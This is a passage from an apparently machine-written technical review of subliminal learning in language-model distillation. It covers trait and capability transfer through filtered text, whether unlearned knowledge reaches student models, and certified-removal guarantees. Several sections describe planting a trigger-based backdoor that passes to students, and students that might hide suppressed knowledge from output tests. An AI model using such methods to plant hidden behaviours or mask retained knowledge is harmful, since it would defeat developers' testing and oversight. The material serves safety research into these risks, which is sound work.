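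They then tested whether this direction caused the transfer. Blocking the vector inside the teacher while it wrote its numbers removed nearly all of the effect, even with the animal prompt in place. Adding the vector to a teacher with no animal prompt produced numbers that passed on the preference. In a trained student, restoring the original activations along the learned direction removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

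On this account, the vector is meant to make the model favour owls, but it also affects which numbers the model chooses, in ways specific to that model. A student with the same weights can reproduce these side effects by learning the vector, and so also acquires the preference for owls. In a different model, an owl vector does not have the same side effects. When Blank and colleagues applied OLMo's own vectors to OLMo, an open model from another developer, it became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same traits.

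*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this account. The researchers used a student that had learned an animal preference from numbers as the text-reading part of an image generator, which then drew that animal more often. Much of the shift in how the student represented images came from a constant component, roughly what a steering vector would add.

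Other results fit less well. Blank and colleagues found that preferences transferred for the animals whose vectors steered the model strongly. In Qwen, vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no steering effect, and none of those preferences transferred. Feng and colleagues later got strong transfer for rabbits and frogs in the same model by adjusting the training settings, so a trait may still transfer even if its vector fails to steer.

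Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, disagree more directly. They compared teachers that had a system prompt with teachers that had a steering vector. Students of the steered teachers learned the vector, but students of the prompted teachers did not, even though they acquired preferences at least as strong. Training only a steering vector on the prompted teachers' numbers, with the model's weights frozen, also did not produce reliable transfer.

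Part of this conflict may come from different definitions of the vector. Blank and colleagues derived theirs from the system prompt, whereas Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs by asking the model to talk about each animal. That could explain why Hadley and Gultepe's vector did not match what the prompted students learned. It doesn't explain their failure to train a vector directly. However, they tried only one layer in each of two models, and Blank and colleagues had used neither model in their main experiments.

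Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between animals and numbers comes from accidental structure in the weights. The link could instead come from meaning. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should obscure a meaningful link but strengthen an accidental one. With the noise, transfer was 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama.

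This supports their view, but the noise may also have made the students' preferences easier to shift. They tested only one version of the experiment and acknowledge that it does not show that noise is the cause in an unaltered model. Their idea also fits much of the other evidence. Accidental structure could explain why a preference changes certain numbers. Those changes appear at divergence tokens, and some students may learn a steering vector from them.

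### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Most of these students learned through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their width, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 correction trains about 65,500.

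Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students at many LoRA ranks on 10,000 number sequences each. Transfer was weak at low and high ranks and strongest at intermediate ones, peaking at rank 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, produced no transfer. Since large distillation runs usually train every weight, this suggested that subliminal learning would rarely occur outside the laboratory.

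They also found that transfer depended on the surrounding prompt. The students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which gives the model's name and maker. At rank 32, a student of a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Switching the correction on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the preference. A tester who removed the default prompt could therefore miss a trait that ordinary users would encounter.

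Feng and colleagues showed that the inverted U in transfer across ranks came from using the same learning rate at every rank. Low ranks need a much higher rate, and when the researchers tuned it for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

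Whether full fine-tuning failed depended on the amount of data. With 500,000 different sequences, students of every rank that Feng and colleagues tested acquired the preference strongly, and so did a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning needed a million sequences to pass on a preference for dogs. Repeating a small dataset worked less well than using a larger one. High-rank students trained 40 times on 10,000 sequences learned less than students trained twice on 25,800.

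Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many free weights can memorise each list separately when there are few examples. A student with tighter limits, or with too many lists to memorise, has to learn what the lists have in common, and a preference for cats may be a simple change that fits them all. Consistent with this, penalising large weights in the correction raised a rank-128 student's preference for cats from 0% to 78%, although a developer might have expected such a penalty to prevent side effects.

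Several other reported failures to transfer have depended on the set-up. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for kangaroos did not transfer in Qwen, but Feng and colleagues transferred it at rank 1. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, while some of Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the target animal almost every time. Blank and colleagues concluded that transfer requires an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, but four other groups have obtained it with plain gradient descent. Finding no transfer in one training set-up is therefore only weak evidence that another will show none. A large distillation run also uses far more text than the full fine-tuning experiments needed for transfer.

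### Transfer between model families

The rule about shared initialization has also weakened for language models. The clearest early exceptions involved ordinary text. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference answers everyday instructions, and filters remove every answer that seems to refer to the preference, yet it still reaches students from other model families. But the filters miss some related content. Feng and colleagues examined such a dataset from a teacher that favoured Catholicism and found words like "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200. When they generated new data and filtered it with a stronger model, the preference transferred about half as well to a rank-1 student. The transfer therefore looks more like a result of incomplete filtering than of a signal hidden in unrelated data.

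Number sequences leave less room for such clues. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million sequences written by a Qwen teacher that favored cats. Before training, the student never named the cat in 1,000 answers; afterward, it did so in a few percent of them. A Qwen student trained on the same sequences named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers. The effect across model families was real but small, and they ran each setting only once.

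*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence. It used small open models, mainly the 160-million-parameter Pythia, which exist in versions that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. Some released versions that were supposed to have different starting weights actually shared them, so the researchers had to retrain their own. A run counted as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

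| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

The success rates were far above chance in every row, so a language-model student can acquire a preference from numbers without sharing its teacher's starting weights. Sharing them still makes a large difference. A typical successful run between unrelated Pythia models gained less than one percentage point, though the largest gain was 61 points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, which a commercial developer would avoid.

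Tang and colleagues found a possible reason why unrelated models can share a signal. They replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random one, drawn according to how often the teacher put each number first in a list. In Pythia, these randomized lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer between copies of the same model. A preference for some numbers over others does not depend on the details of one model's weights, so it might pass more easily to an unrelated model. In OLMo, however, the randomized lists kept only 5% to 36% of the transfer, and in earlier experiments with larger chat models, shuffling the numbers had removed most of the effect.

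Traits passed between different models more easily through soft labels. In on-policy distillation on ordinary text, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The pairs included Pythia models of very different sizes and two generations of Qwen. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the different model was a more effective teacher than one built from the student's own base model.

The researchers had screened animal words out of the text, but the teacher still gave bear-related words higher probabilities at many positions, and the student learned much of the preference from those probabilities. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, the researchers removed animal names from the loss, and transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million one almost vanished. Between copies of the same model, it fell sharply but did not disappear. So between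 different models, the preference passed mostly through the teacher's probabilities for the relevant words, as the secret town's 5% would.

All of these students, even those with different starting weights, had been pretrained and had already learned what a bear was before distillation. Tang and colleagues also tried students from early in pretraining, which for Pythia lasts 143,000 steps. With soft labels, students taken at step 2,000 learned almost nothing from later teachers, while students from step 4,000 could acquire the preference. With sampled numbers, strong transfer appeared only much later. A student that starts distillation without pretraining may likewise be unable to pick up a trait at first but become able to while the same teacher is still supplying its targets.

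## Whether suppressed knowledge can pass through unrelated data

In early experiments on subliminal learning in language models, students picked up simple traits that a prompt could also have produced, such as a preference for owls. A model that comes to prefer owls already knew what an owl is, so these experiments did not test whether a student can acquire knowledge it lacks.

### Capabilities that passed through filtered text

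In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model, on 50,000 worked examples of a function that no student could have seen before. The function was a small neural network with 420 random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. They then had the teacher continue 250,000 short word lists and answer 10,000 everyday instructions, and discarded any text that contained a digit or a word from the task.

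The student was another copy of the same Qwen model. The researchers took the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, deleted digits, number words and words such as "minus" from those lists too, and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the rest. They scored the results by R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that a model's predictions explain. Perfect predictions score 1, and always giving the average answer scores 0.

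| Source of the predictions | R² on 3,000 new inputs |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 |
| Student trained on soft labels | 0.38 |
| Linear formula fitted to the worked examples | 0.27 |
| Student trained on sampled tokens | 0.00 |

A student could score above zero by learning only that one output tends to rise with one input. Beating the linear formula requires learning some of the function's nonlinear part. This student did beat it, but it was the best of three. With two other random networks, the students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below their linear formulas. So part of an arbitrary function did pass through unrelated text, but the evidence that the harder, nonlinear part passed is weaker.

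The student trained on sampled tokens learned nothing useful about the function, but all its answers had the required format of four whole numbers. Only 3 of the original model's 3,000 answers had that format.

Training on sampled tokens was enough to transfer a skill that the student already had in a weak form. The original Qwen model was right 27.3% of the time when asked how often a letter occurs in a list of about a dozen unusual words. After training on 11,000 everyday answers written by a teacher that scored 95.2%, a student scored 59.8%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. The student scored 59.8% with LoRA restricted to the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, but only 44.1% with LoRA on every layer.

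These skills were also harder to imitate than a liking for an animal. The best instruction that Dubiński and colleagues could write raised letter-counting accuracy only to 29.8%, and a steering vector optimised for the task raised it to 48.8%. When the correct count was between 11 and 15, which was higher than any in the teacher's training, the student was right 11.1% of the time and the steered model was never right. A single steering vector may explain how a preference passes to the student, but it does not seem to fully explain how these skills do.

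The researchers also passed on a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. The teachers answered in French if the prompt included a female name. Students trained on soft labels for the half of the number sequences most characteristic of the teacher answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts, compared with 95.5% for their teachers. They never did so for prompts with male names or no names. Students trained on sampled tokens needed 50 times as many sequences to pick up the backdoor, and their rate of French answers to prompts with female names peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

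The letter-counting skill did not transfer to a student with a different base model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 9.8% before training on the letter-counting teacher's answers and 9.5% after, while its control scored 9.3%. It could have learned the skill, since direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%. The test covered only one task and one pair of models.

### Teachers that hide what they know

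These teachers would all have shown their capability if asked the right question, but an unlearned teacher would not. In both cases, the unrelated text never requires the capability, so a student can learn only from the capability's side effects on other outputs. Unlearning changes the weights a second time, which might leave those side effects alone, cancel them or add new ones.

The French rule shows that a capability can transfer even if it is inactive while the teacher writes. A list of numbers contains no female names, so nothing triggered the rule. *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning* reports a similar experiment in which an untriggered backdoor passed weakly to a student, but lost its trigger and became permanently active. Suppression also resembles a conditional rule, roughly "answer well unless the question is about this subject". A student that picked up the knowledge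 but lost the condition would display what its teacher had hidden. This is only a possibility, and the students in *Beyond Owls* kept their condition.

Another partial analogy is a teacher that is hostile to a subject. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers prompted to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named the cat in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model, so the topic had passed to them without the hostility. Other traits gave different results. Students of teachers that hated crimson named it as their favourite colour in 3% of answers, compared with 65% for students of teachers that loved it.

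*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found a comparable effect in ordinary prose, where the student picked up a bias even from text whose meaning opposed it. An unlearned teacher might likewise make its student unusually inclined towards the subject the teacher was trained to forget. But the students in these experiments already knew about cats, and a student could become inclined towards toxicology without learning how to make a toxin.

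### What the shared-initialization theorem implies

Under the theorem about shared starting weights, if the teacher's weights differ only slightly from the student's starting weights, the student's first step never points away from the teacher. This allows some predictions, but nobody appears to have tested them on an unlearned teacher.

If a student starts from the pretrained model before unlearning, it differs from the teacher only by the change that unlearning made. Training on unrelated text therefore pulls the student towards the suppression, if it pulls it anywhere. The student is a risk even if no knowledge passes from the teacher, because it already has the knowledge. It might also learn to hide that knowledge without seeing any forget examples, and an output test would then overstate how much had been removed from its weights.

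The pull is probably weak. Its strength is proportional to ‖JU‖², where JU is the effect of unlearning on the outputs the student copies. The retain term in most unlearning methods limits that effect, whereas the teachers in *Beyond Owls* had no such constraint.

A student that starts from the teacher's original random weights is in a different position. Let K be the change in weights that came from learning the forbidden knowledge. Leaving aside everything else the teacher learned, the difference is now K + U, so the theorem guarantees movement towards learning and suppression combined. For the learning part alone, the inner product with the student's first step is

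η( ‖JK‖² + JK · JU )

where η is the learning rate. The first term cannot be negative, but the second can be. Suppose the student copies one unrelated output, which learning the knowledge raised by 0.5.

| Effect of unlearning on the same output | Value in the brackets | Student's first step |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15 | Away from the knowledge |
| −0.5 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 | No movement |
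| −0.2 | 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 | Towards the knowledge |
| 0 | 0.25 | Towards the knowledge, as if no unlearning had happened |

The last row suggests that keeping a model useful could conflict with keeping its student ignorant of the removed knowledge. An unlearning method that perfectly preserved the teacher's behaviour on unrelated text would also preserve any trace the knowledge had left there, and developers have good reasons to want that behaviour preserved.

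The formula is unreliable for a model trained from scratch, however, because it assumes small changes in weights and pretraining makes very large ones. Everything else the teacher learned would also add terms of unknown sign. The practical lesson is to give a fresh student a new random seed. This is easy to get wrong, and some released Pythia models unexpectedly shared their starting weights.

The small-change assumption is more reasonable for a student that shares a pretrained ancestor with the teacher but never had the knowledge. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model on customer records, unlearns some of them, and distils the result into a clean copy of the same open model. The copy holds none of those records, but it is not a fresh model because it shares the teacher's pretraining. Apart from the unlearning step, this is the same setup in which capabilities passed through unrelated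 text in *Beyond Owls*. The sign of the effect is still uncertain, but if suppressed knowledge can pass through unrelated data at all, it is most likely to do so in this setup.

### How the two bodies of evidence fit together

The results on fresh students and on subliminal learning are easier to reconcile than they look, although they seem to disagree about whether hidden traits reach a student. Alex Cloud, who led the original study of subliminal learning, also co-wrote the unlearning paper by Lee and colleagues.

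The main difference is in the students' starting weights. In *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, Lee argues that a training step on the teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher only if both started from the same weights, so a fresh student learns the behaviour the teacher shows and not the knowledge it suppresses. The Nemotron result fits this, as do the weaker transfers between unrelated Pythia models. Using a fresh student blocks the best-documented way for a hidden trait to pass from teacher to student.

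The Korean experiments also bear on this question. About half of the distillation text was English, which counts as unrelated data here, and the teachers supplying its soft labels still had Korean hidden in their weights. The fresh students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers did. But the students were also trained on Korean text with nearly uninformative targets, which could have counteracted anything that leaked through the English. Foote's informal filtering test left out the Korean text, and Korean did not transfer there either.

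Lee's explanation is too absolute, though. Researchers have since shown preferences passing between models with different starting weights. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, also note that transfer across models is possible when the teacher responds to a broad range of requests, and distillation at pretraining scale uses about the broadest text there is.

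The theory also has a gap. In the digit experiments by Brockers and colleagues, a random class head blocked transfer because training never updated it. But training a fresh language model on full probabilities does update the layer that the model later uses to answer questions about the forgotten subject.

Long training could make that layer compatible with the teacher's. A model's scores are the product of its output weights, W, and its last hidden layer, h. To match the teacher, the student needs

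W(student) × h(student) = W(teacher) × h(teacher)

apart from a constant that softmax ignores. The student might do this with hidden values twice as large as the teacher's and output weights half as large. More generally, if the match holds over varied enough text and the student's layer is wide enough, its last hidden layer has to contain a linear recoding of the information that the teacher uses to choose words. The two output layers can then become compatible even though they began as unrelated random numbers.

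This argument removes one obstacle to transfer, but it does not show that the hidden knowledge would reach the student. Suppose unlearning left knowledge of Korean intact in the teacher's early layers but cut it off before the last one. A student could reproduce the last layer perfectly without forming the same early layers. Still, the argument means that the failures in digit networks do not prove that transfer would fail in language models.

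A student's failure to learn a trait also does not prove that the data contain no information about it. Hu and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, numbers generated by a prompted teacher identify its prompt, because no other prompt makes the same model fit the data as well. Their method for finding that prompt identified the teacher's trait even for some datasets from which students had learned nothing. Students then learned the trait when the researchers either added meaningless tokens to the system prompt or trained only the table that converts tokens into vectors. However, the search used the model that generated the data, and a fresh student has no access to that model's weights. The method also searches for a prompt, which could describe a preference for cats much more easily than the contents of a chemistry textbook.

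### A direct test

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether a student trained on unrelated data from an unlearned teacher relearns the hidden knowledge faster. *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships* (Sui, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closest. It trained students that recovered labels from unlearned image classifiers, but the inputs included the forgotten images.

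The simplest test would add an unlearning step to the random-function experiment. Researchers would teach function A to a copy of a model, then apply unlearning until the copy predicted A's outputs no better than guessing their average would. They would collect the copy's soft labels on filtered text and use them to train a clean copy of the original model. They would then run a relearning attack, fine-tuning this student on examples of A and counting how many it needed to reach, say, an R² of 0.5 on new inputs.

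A random function suits this purpose better than biology questions. It cannot have been in the original model's pretraining data, and the model cannot work it out by reasoning, so any head start a student has must come from the teacher. The comparison needs at least four students.

| What the student's teacher learned | What its speed in learning A would reveal |
|---|---|
| Function A, then unlearning of A | Whether suppressed knowledge passed |
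| Function B, then unlearning of B | The effect of a familiar answer format and of unlearning itself |
| Function A, with no unlearning | Whether the set-up can transmit the function at all |
| Neither function | The effect of training on the filtered text |

Function B would be another random network with the same format. Without this control, the results could easily be misleading. The student trained on sampled tokens in *Beyond Owls* learned the answer format but not the function, and such a student might relearn faster simply because it already knew the format. If the student of teacher A learned A faster than the student of teacher B did, and the student of teacher B learned B faster, the difference would have to come from the functions themselves.

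The student of the teacher that never unlearned A is just as important. If A does not reach that student, a failure to transmit the suppressed version cannot be attributed to the suppression. This could happen because transfer is fragile. The French rule appeared in fewer than 1% of answers when LoRA covered every layer at rank 8, and Nief and colleagues found no transfer with full fine-tuning on a small dataset. The researchers would also need to test several functions and run each several times, since the rates for the three students that learned the French rule ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

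A test for suppressed knowledge needs an attack strong enough to recover it. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model could seem robust when the attacker retrained it only on retain data, yet recover most of the forgotten content once the attacker added forget examples. The optimizer also mattered. No model in that comparison recovered any of it under plain gradient descent, so a tester who used only that method would have judged them all robust.

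Unrelated text should have little effect by itself. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning unlearned models on samples unrelated to the forget set did not restore the knowledge, but a small number of relevant samples restored it fully. Those models still had the suppressed knowledge in their weights, which the clean copy would not. If the student whose teacher learned neither function still gained a head start, the most likely cause would be a flaw in the filter or the attack.

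A version for newly initialized students could reuse the Korean experiment. The teacher would again be a bilingual model with its Korean suppressed by MaxEnt, but the students would train only on English, with Korean characters removed from both the text and the soft labels. One student would start from a new random seed and another from the teacher's original seed. They should be compared with a student distilled on the same English text from an oracle that never learned Korean but has also gone through MaxEnt on it. An ordinary oracle would not control for the effects of MaxEnt itself.

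This would be a small project by current standards, with 100 million parameters and about a billion tokens per student. If only the student with the teacher's seed relearned Korean faster than its control, the result would support Lee's explanation, and using a new seed would be an easy precaution. If the student with a new seed also relearned Korean faster than its control, random starting weights would not be enough to keep hidden knowledge out.

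## Which guarantees survive distillation

Some mathematical guarantees limit how far an unlearned teacher can differ from one retrained without the forgotten data. Under certain conditions a student inherits the same limit, whereas a teacher that passes a set of tests may still produce a student that fails them. The guarantees also cover every route by which knowledge could reach the student, including undiscovered ones. Experiments can test only the routes that researchers have thought of, and subliminal learning came as a surprise.

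### Exact unlearning and certified removal

Training is partly random, so retraining a model without a given record could produce many different models, some more probable than others. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines unlearning as exact if training on the record and then unlearning it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the record.

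Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow a small difference. Their standard, (ε, δ)-certified removal, requires two inequalities to hold for every set G of possible models:

P(unlearned model is in G) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in G) + δ

P(retrained model is in G) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in G) + δ

The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small chance that this limit fails. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

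Guo and colleagues show that unlearned weights can be very close to the retrained ones and still reveal the deleted record. Suppose a simple model has one weight per customer, which stays at exactly zero unless that customer's record is in the training data. Unlearning shrinks one weight from 1 to 0.001. The model is now very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that the record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues therefore add random noise during training to hide whatever unlearning leaves behind.

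### The post-processing proof

Suppose that a developer fixes the distillation text, the student's starting weights and the random seed. Each possible teacher then leads to exactly one student. Let G be any set of students, such as all those that would pass a certain recovery test, and let G* be the set of teachers whose students end up in G. A student is in G exactly when its teacher is in G*. Certified removal applies to every set of teachers, including G*, so

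P(student of unlearned teacher is in G)
= P(unlearned teacher is in G*)
≤ e^ε × P(retrained teacher is in G*) + δ
= e^ε × P(student of retrained teacher is in G) + δ

The other inequality follows in the same way. In practice the seed is random, but the result holds for each seed and therefore for the average over seeds, as long as the seed doesn't depend on the teacher.

This is a case of a more general result, that any function of the unlearned model, random or not, keeps the guarantee. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) calls this post-processing and states it for unlearning methods that store no extra information about the training data. The argument above also works for methods that do, provided the distillation doesn't use that information. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports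 a similar result for fine-tuning an unlearned model on retained data.

The proof doesn't depend on how knowledge might pass from teacher to student. It covers students of any size, whether trained on soft labels, sampled tokens or number lists. It also covers students of students, and all the students of one teacher taken together.

Suppose that a retrained teacher's student would pass some recovery test with probability 0.05, and that the unlearned teacher has a guarantee with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001. The unlearned teacher's student then passes with a probability of at most

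e^0.5 × 0.05 + 0.001 = 1.649 × 0.05 + 0.001 ≈ 0.083

The cap of 0.083 applies to any test that the retrained teacher's student would pass 5% of the time. The test can be a relearning attack that uses the forgotten data, or an attempt to infer from the student whether a record was in the teacher's training set.

The cap rises as deletion requests accumulate. Huang and Canonne show that, for a common type of method, the ε values of successive requests add up. After four requests at these settings, ε is 2, δ is about 0.01, and the cap on the same test rises from 0.083 to about 0.38. A developer who distils a new student after many deletions therefore needs the teacher's cumulative ε and δ, not the values for the latest request.

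Guarantees about the distance between weights, like those of Zhao and colleagues, don't carry over to a student as easily, because distillation can magnify a small difference. If the retrained teacher gives "yes" a score of −0.001 and the released one gives it +0.001, then under greedy decoding the retrained teacher outputs "no" and the released one outputs "yes", and their students learn opposite answers. Zhao and colleagues also describe a certificate that can establish that both models have the same top answer for each input on a fixed list. A student trained only on those inputs and answers would receive the same data from either teacher.

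### Where the premises fail

The proof gives a useful result only if the developer would have used the same distillation text and starting weights had the forgotten data never existed. Retained data meet this condition.

Suppose a hospital uses a certified method to remove a patient's record from a teacher, then distils the teacher on an archive that still contains the record. The inequality still holds, but it now compares the student with another student that was also trained on that archive. If the other student would reveal the patient's diagnosis 60% of the time, the hospital's student could do the same without violating the guarantee.

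This conflicts with the experiments on fresh students, where including the Korean text may have helped keep the students from learning Korean. Even if the teachers had had a certified guarantee, the proof would only have compared their students with an oracle's student that was also trained on Korean text. The claim that such a student learns little Korean from the text is based on the oracle-matching experiment.

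Starting weights trained on the data cause the same problem, because both students in the comparison then begin with the knowledge. Guo and colleagues offer a partial remedy for a related case, in which a certified linear model sits on top of a network trained on the same private data. The lower network must be trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result. The combined guarantee's ε is then the sum of the two parts' ε values, and its δ is the sum of their δ values.

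The same addition should work for a student with privately trained starting weights and a certified teacher, if the two training runs are independent. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001 for each, the cap in the earlier example rises to about 0.14. However, private training can greatly reduce accuracy. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, on photographs of house numbers at ε of about 0.1, a fully private network scored only 22.7%. Using the private network only to extract features, with a certified linear layer on top, raised this to 71.2%.

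If the developer distilled the student before the teacher unlearned anything, the proof doesn't apply. That student is a function of the original teacher, and later changes to the teacher don't affect the student's weights. The proof also doesn't apply to a new student trained on soft labels saved from the original teacher.

### Why a pass on tests is different

A test-based certificate is a record of how a teacher answered a list of questions. It is weak evidence of what knowledge a student inherits when the student starts from a copy of the teacher's weights, because models with the same outputs can have different weights. In the oracle-matching experiment, the copy of the base model had almost the same outputs as the oracle but still relearned Korean quickly.

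A newly initialized student learns only from the teacher's outputs. The removal would therefore survive distillation if, throughout the distillation text, the teacher's outputs matched those of a model that never learned the secret town. But a list of test questions covers very little of that text, so a teacher that passes them all could still reveal the town elsewhere.

A student can even fail the same unlearning test its teacher passed. If the teacher ranks 54 only slightly above 56 as the answer to 7 × 8, a small copying error could lead the student to rank 56 first and answer correctly.

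Many tests also lack a comparison with a retrained model, which a formal guarantee depends on. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, compared unlearned models with a retrained one, but several later papers dropped that comparison and counted a failure to reproduce the answers as success. A model that refuses every question does well on that measure, although a retrained model would often give a partly correct answer.

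### Why a student can do better than its teacher

Post-processing limits how much information about the forgotten data can reach the student, but distillation may transfer less than that limit, or none.

In the toy model whose output is a × b, a model with a suppressed skill might have a = 2.8 and b = 0, while a model that never learned the skill might have a = 0.1 and b = 0. Anyone who sees the weights can tell the two apart, so the suppressed teacher has no useful guarantee. But both models output 0, so students trained on their outputs get the same targets. If the rest of the training is also the same, the suppressed teacher's student is identical to one taught by the model that never learned the skill. The student therefore has exact removal, even though its teacher does not.

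The fresh students in Unlearn-and-Distill resemble this case, because they relearned more slowly than their teachers. So a teacher's failure under a relearning attack doesn't show that its student would fail too. But to prove that a real student has exact removal, a developer would have to show that its teacher's outputs match a retrained teacher's on all the distillation text. Nobody has done this for a language model.

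### Updating a student after its teacher unlearns

Companies often receive requests to delete training records after they have distilled a model. A developer could try to unlearn a record from the student directly, but the student's weights and the record may not contain enough information to do this correctly. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that different datasets can produce the same trained model but require very different results after the same deletion. For example, suppose a "model" stores only the largest number in its data. The datasets {3, 10} and {9, 10} both produce 10, but deleting the 10 should leave 3 in the first case and 9 in the second.

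Retraining avoids this problem, and Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to reduce the computation it requires. The developer divides the training data into separate shards and trains one small model on each, adding the data in slices and saving a checkpoint before each new slice. The system combines the models' predictions by voting or averaging. When someone asks for a record's deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained that record, starting from the last checkpoint saved before the record was used.

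With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchases and 2.45 times as fast on the house-number dataset, and it lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five answers fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a pretrained network reduced that loss to about two points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover a record that was also in the pretraining data.

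Distillation breaks the separation that SISA relies on. Quan, Li and Montana (2025), in *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation*, study a teacher and a student, each made of several small models. Normally, every part of the student learns from the average of the teacher's parts. When one teacher part unlearns a record, that average changes, so the whole student has to train again.

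PURGE assigns each teacher part to one part of the student. With 32 teacher parts and eight student parts, each student part has four teachers and splits its data into four chunks. The first teacher labels the first chunk, the first two label the second with their average output, and so on until all four label the last. If the third teacher has to unlearn a record, the developer relabels the last two chunks and retrains only that student part, starting from the checkpoint saved before the third chunk.

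Quan and colleagues derive the speed-up over retraining the whole student:

speed-up = N × (6c²r + 6c) / (4c²r + 3cr + 3c − r + 3)

N is the number of student parts, c is the number of teachers assigned to each student part, and r is the number of slices per chunk. With 32 teacher parts and one slice per chunk, the formula gives these values.

| Student parts (N) | Teachers per student part (c) | Speed-up |
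|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 10.7 |
| 32 | 1 | 32 |

In a simulation of 100 deletion requests on the MNIST digits, the measured speedup closely followed the formula, reaching about 32 times with 32 student parts. These measurements leave out the teacher's own retraining and the relabelling. With 32 parts each, the PURGE student and an ordinary SISA student scored almost the same on MNIST (97.16% and 97.08%) and on the house numbers (83.09% and 83.44%).

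The saving depends on handling requests one at a time. If a company processed 100 random requests together, they would affect about 31 of the 32 student parts on average, which would eliminate almost all of the saving. If a record is also in the student's distillation data, it must be removed from there too, which can mean retraining a second student part.

PURGE also produces a group of small students, each trained on a fraction of the data, but a company that distils a language model usually wants one network. Quan and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left large language models to future work. On CIFAR-100, the hardest of their datasets, the teacher scored 30.5% and the 32-part students about 26–27%.

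### How far the proofs reach for language models

Most proofs of certified removal assume that the training loss has a single lowest point, as it does for suitably regularised linear models, but the loss of a deep network has many low points. *SoK* (2026), a survey, describes methods that obtain guarantees for deep networks by adding noise during fine-tuning, but still treats the problem as a barrier to using certified unlearning on large models.

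Researchers can avoid the barrier by certifying only a small part of a model. Guo and colleagues put a certified linear layer on a network trained on public photographs. The layer could handle more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Zhao and colleagues did something similar with a simple output layer on top of a frozen language model with 3 billion parameters. A student of such a model would inherit the guarantee for records used to train the output layer, but not for anything the frozen network learned in pretraining.

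The common unlearning methods for language models have no such guarantee. According to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), most practical approaches are local, meaning they work mainly from the forget examples, while certified methods typically need more information or make assumptions about the original training. Lee and colleagues used GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU to unlearn their teacher models, so those models have no guarantee that the post-processing proof could extend to their students.

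A certifier also needs to know how the developer trained the teacher. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proves that no after-the-fact unlearning method with a guarantee for every training algorithm can do better than retraining from scratch. A company that downloads a model without knowing how its maker trained it is therefore unlikely to be able to prove that it removed something from the weights.

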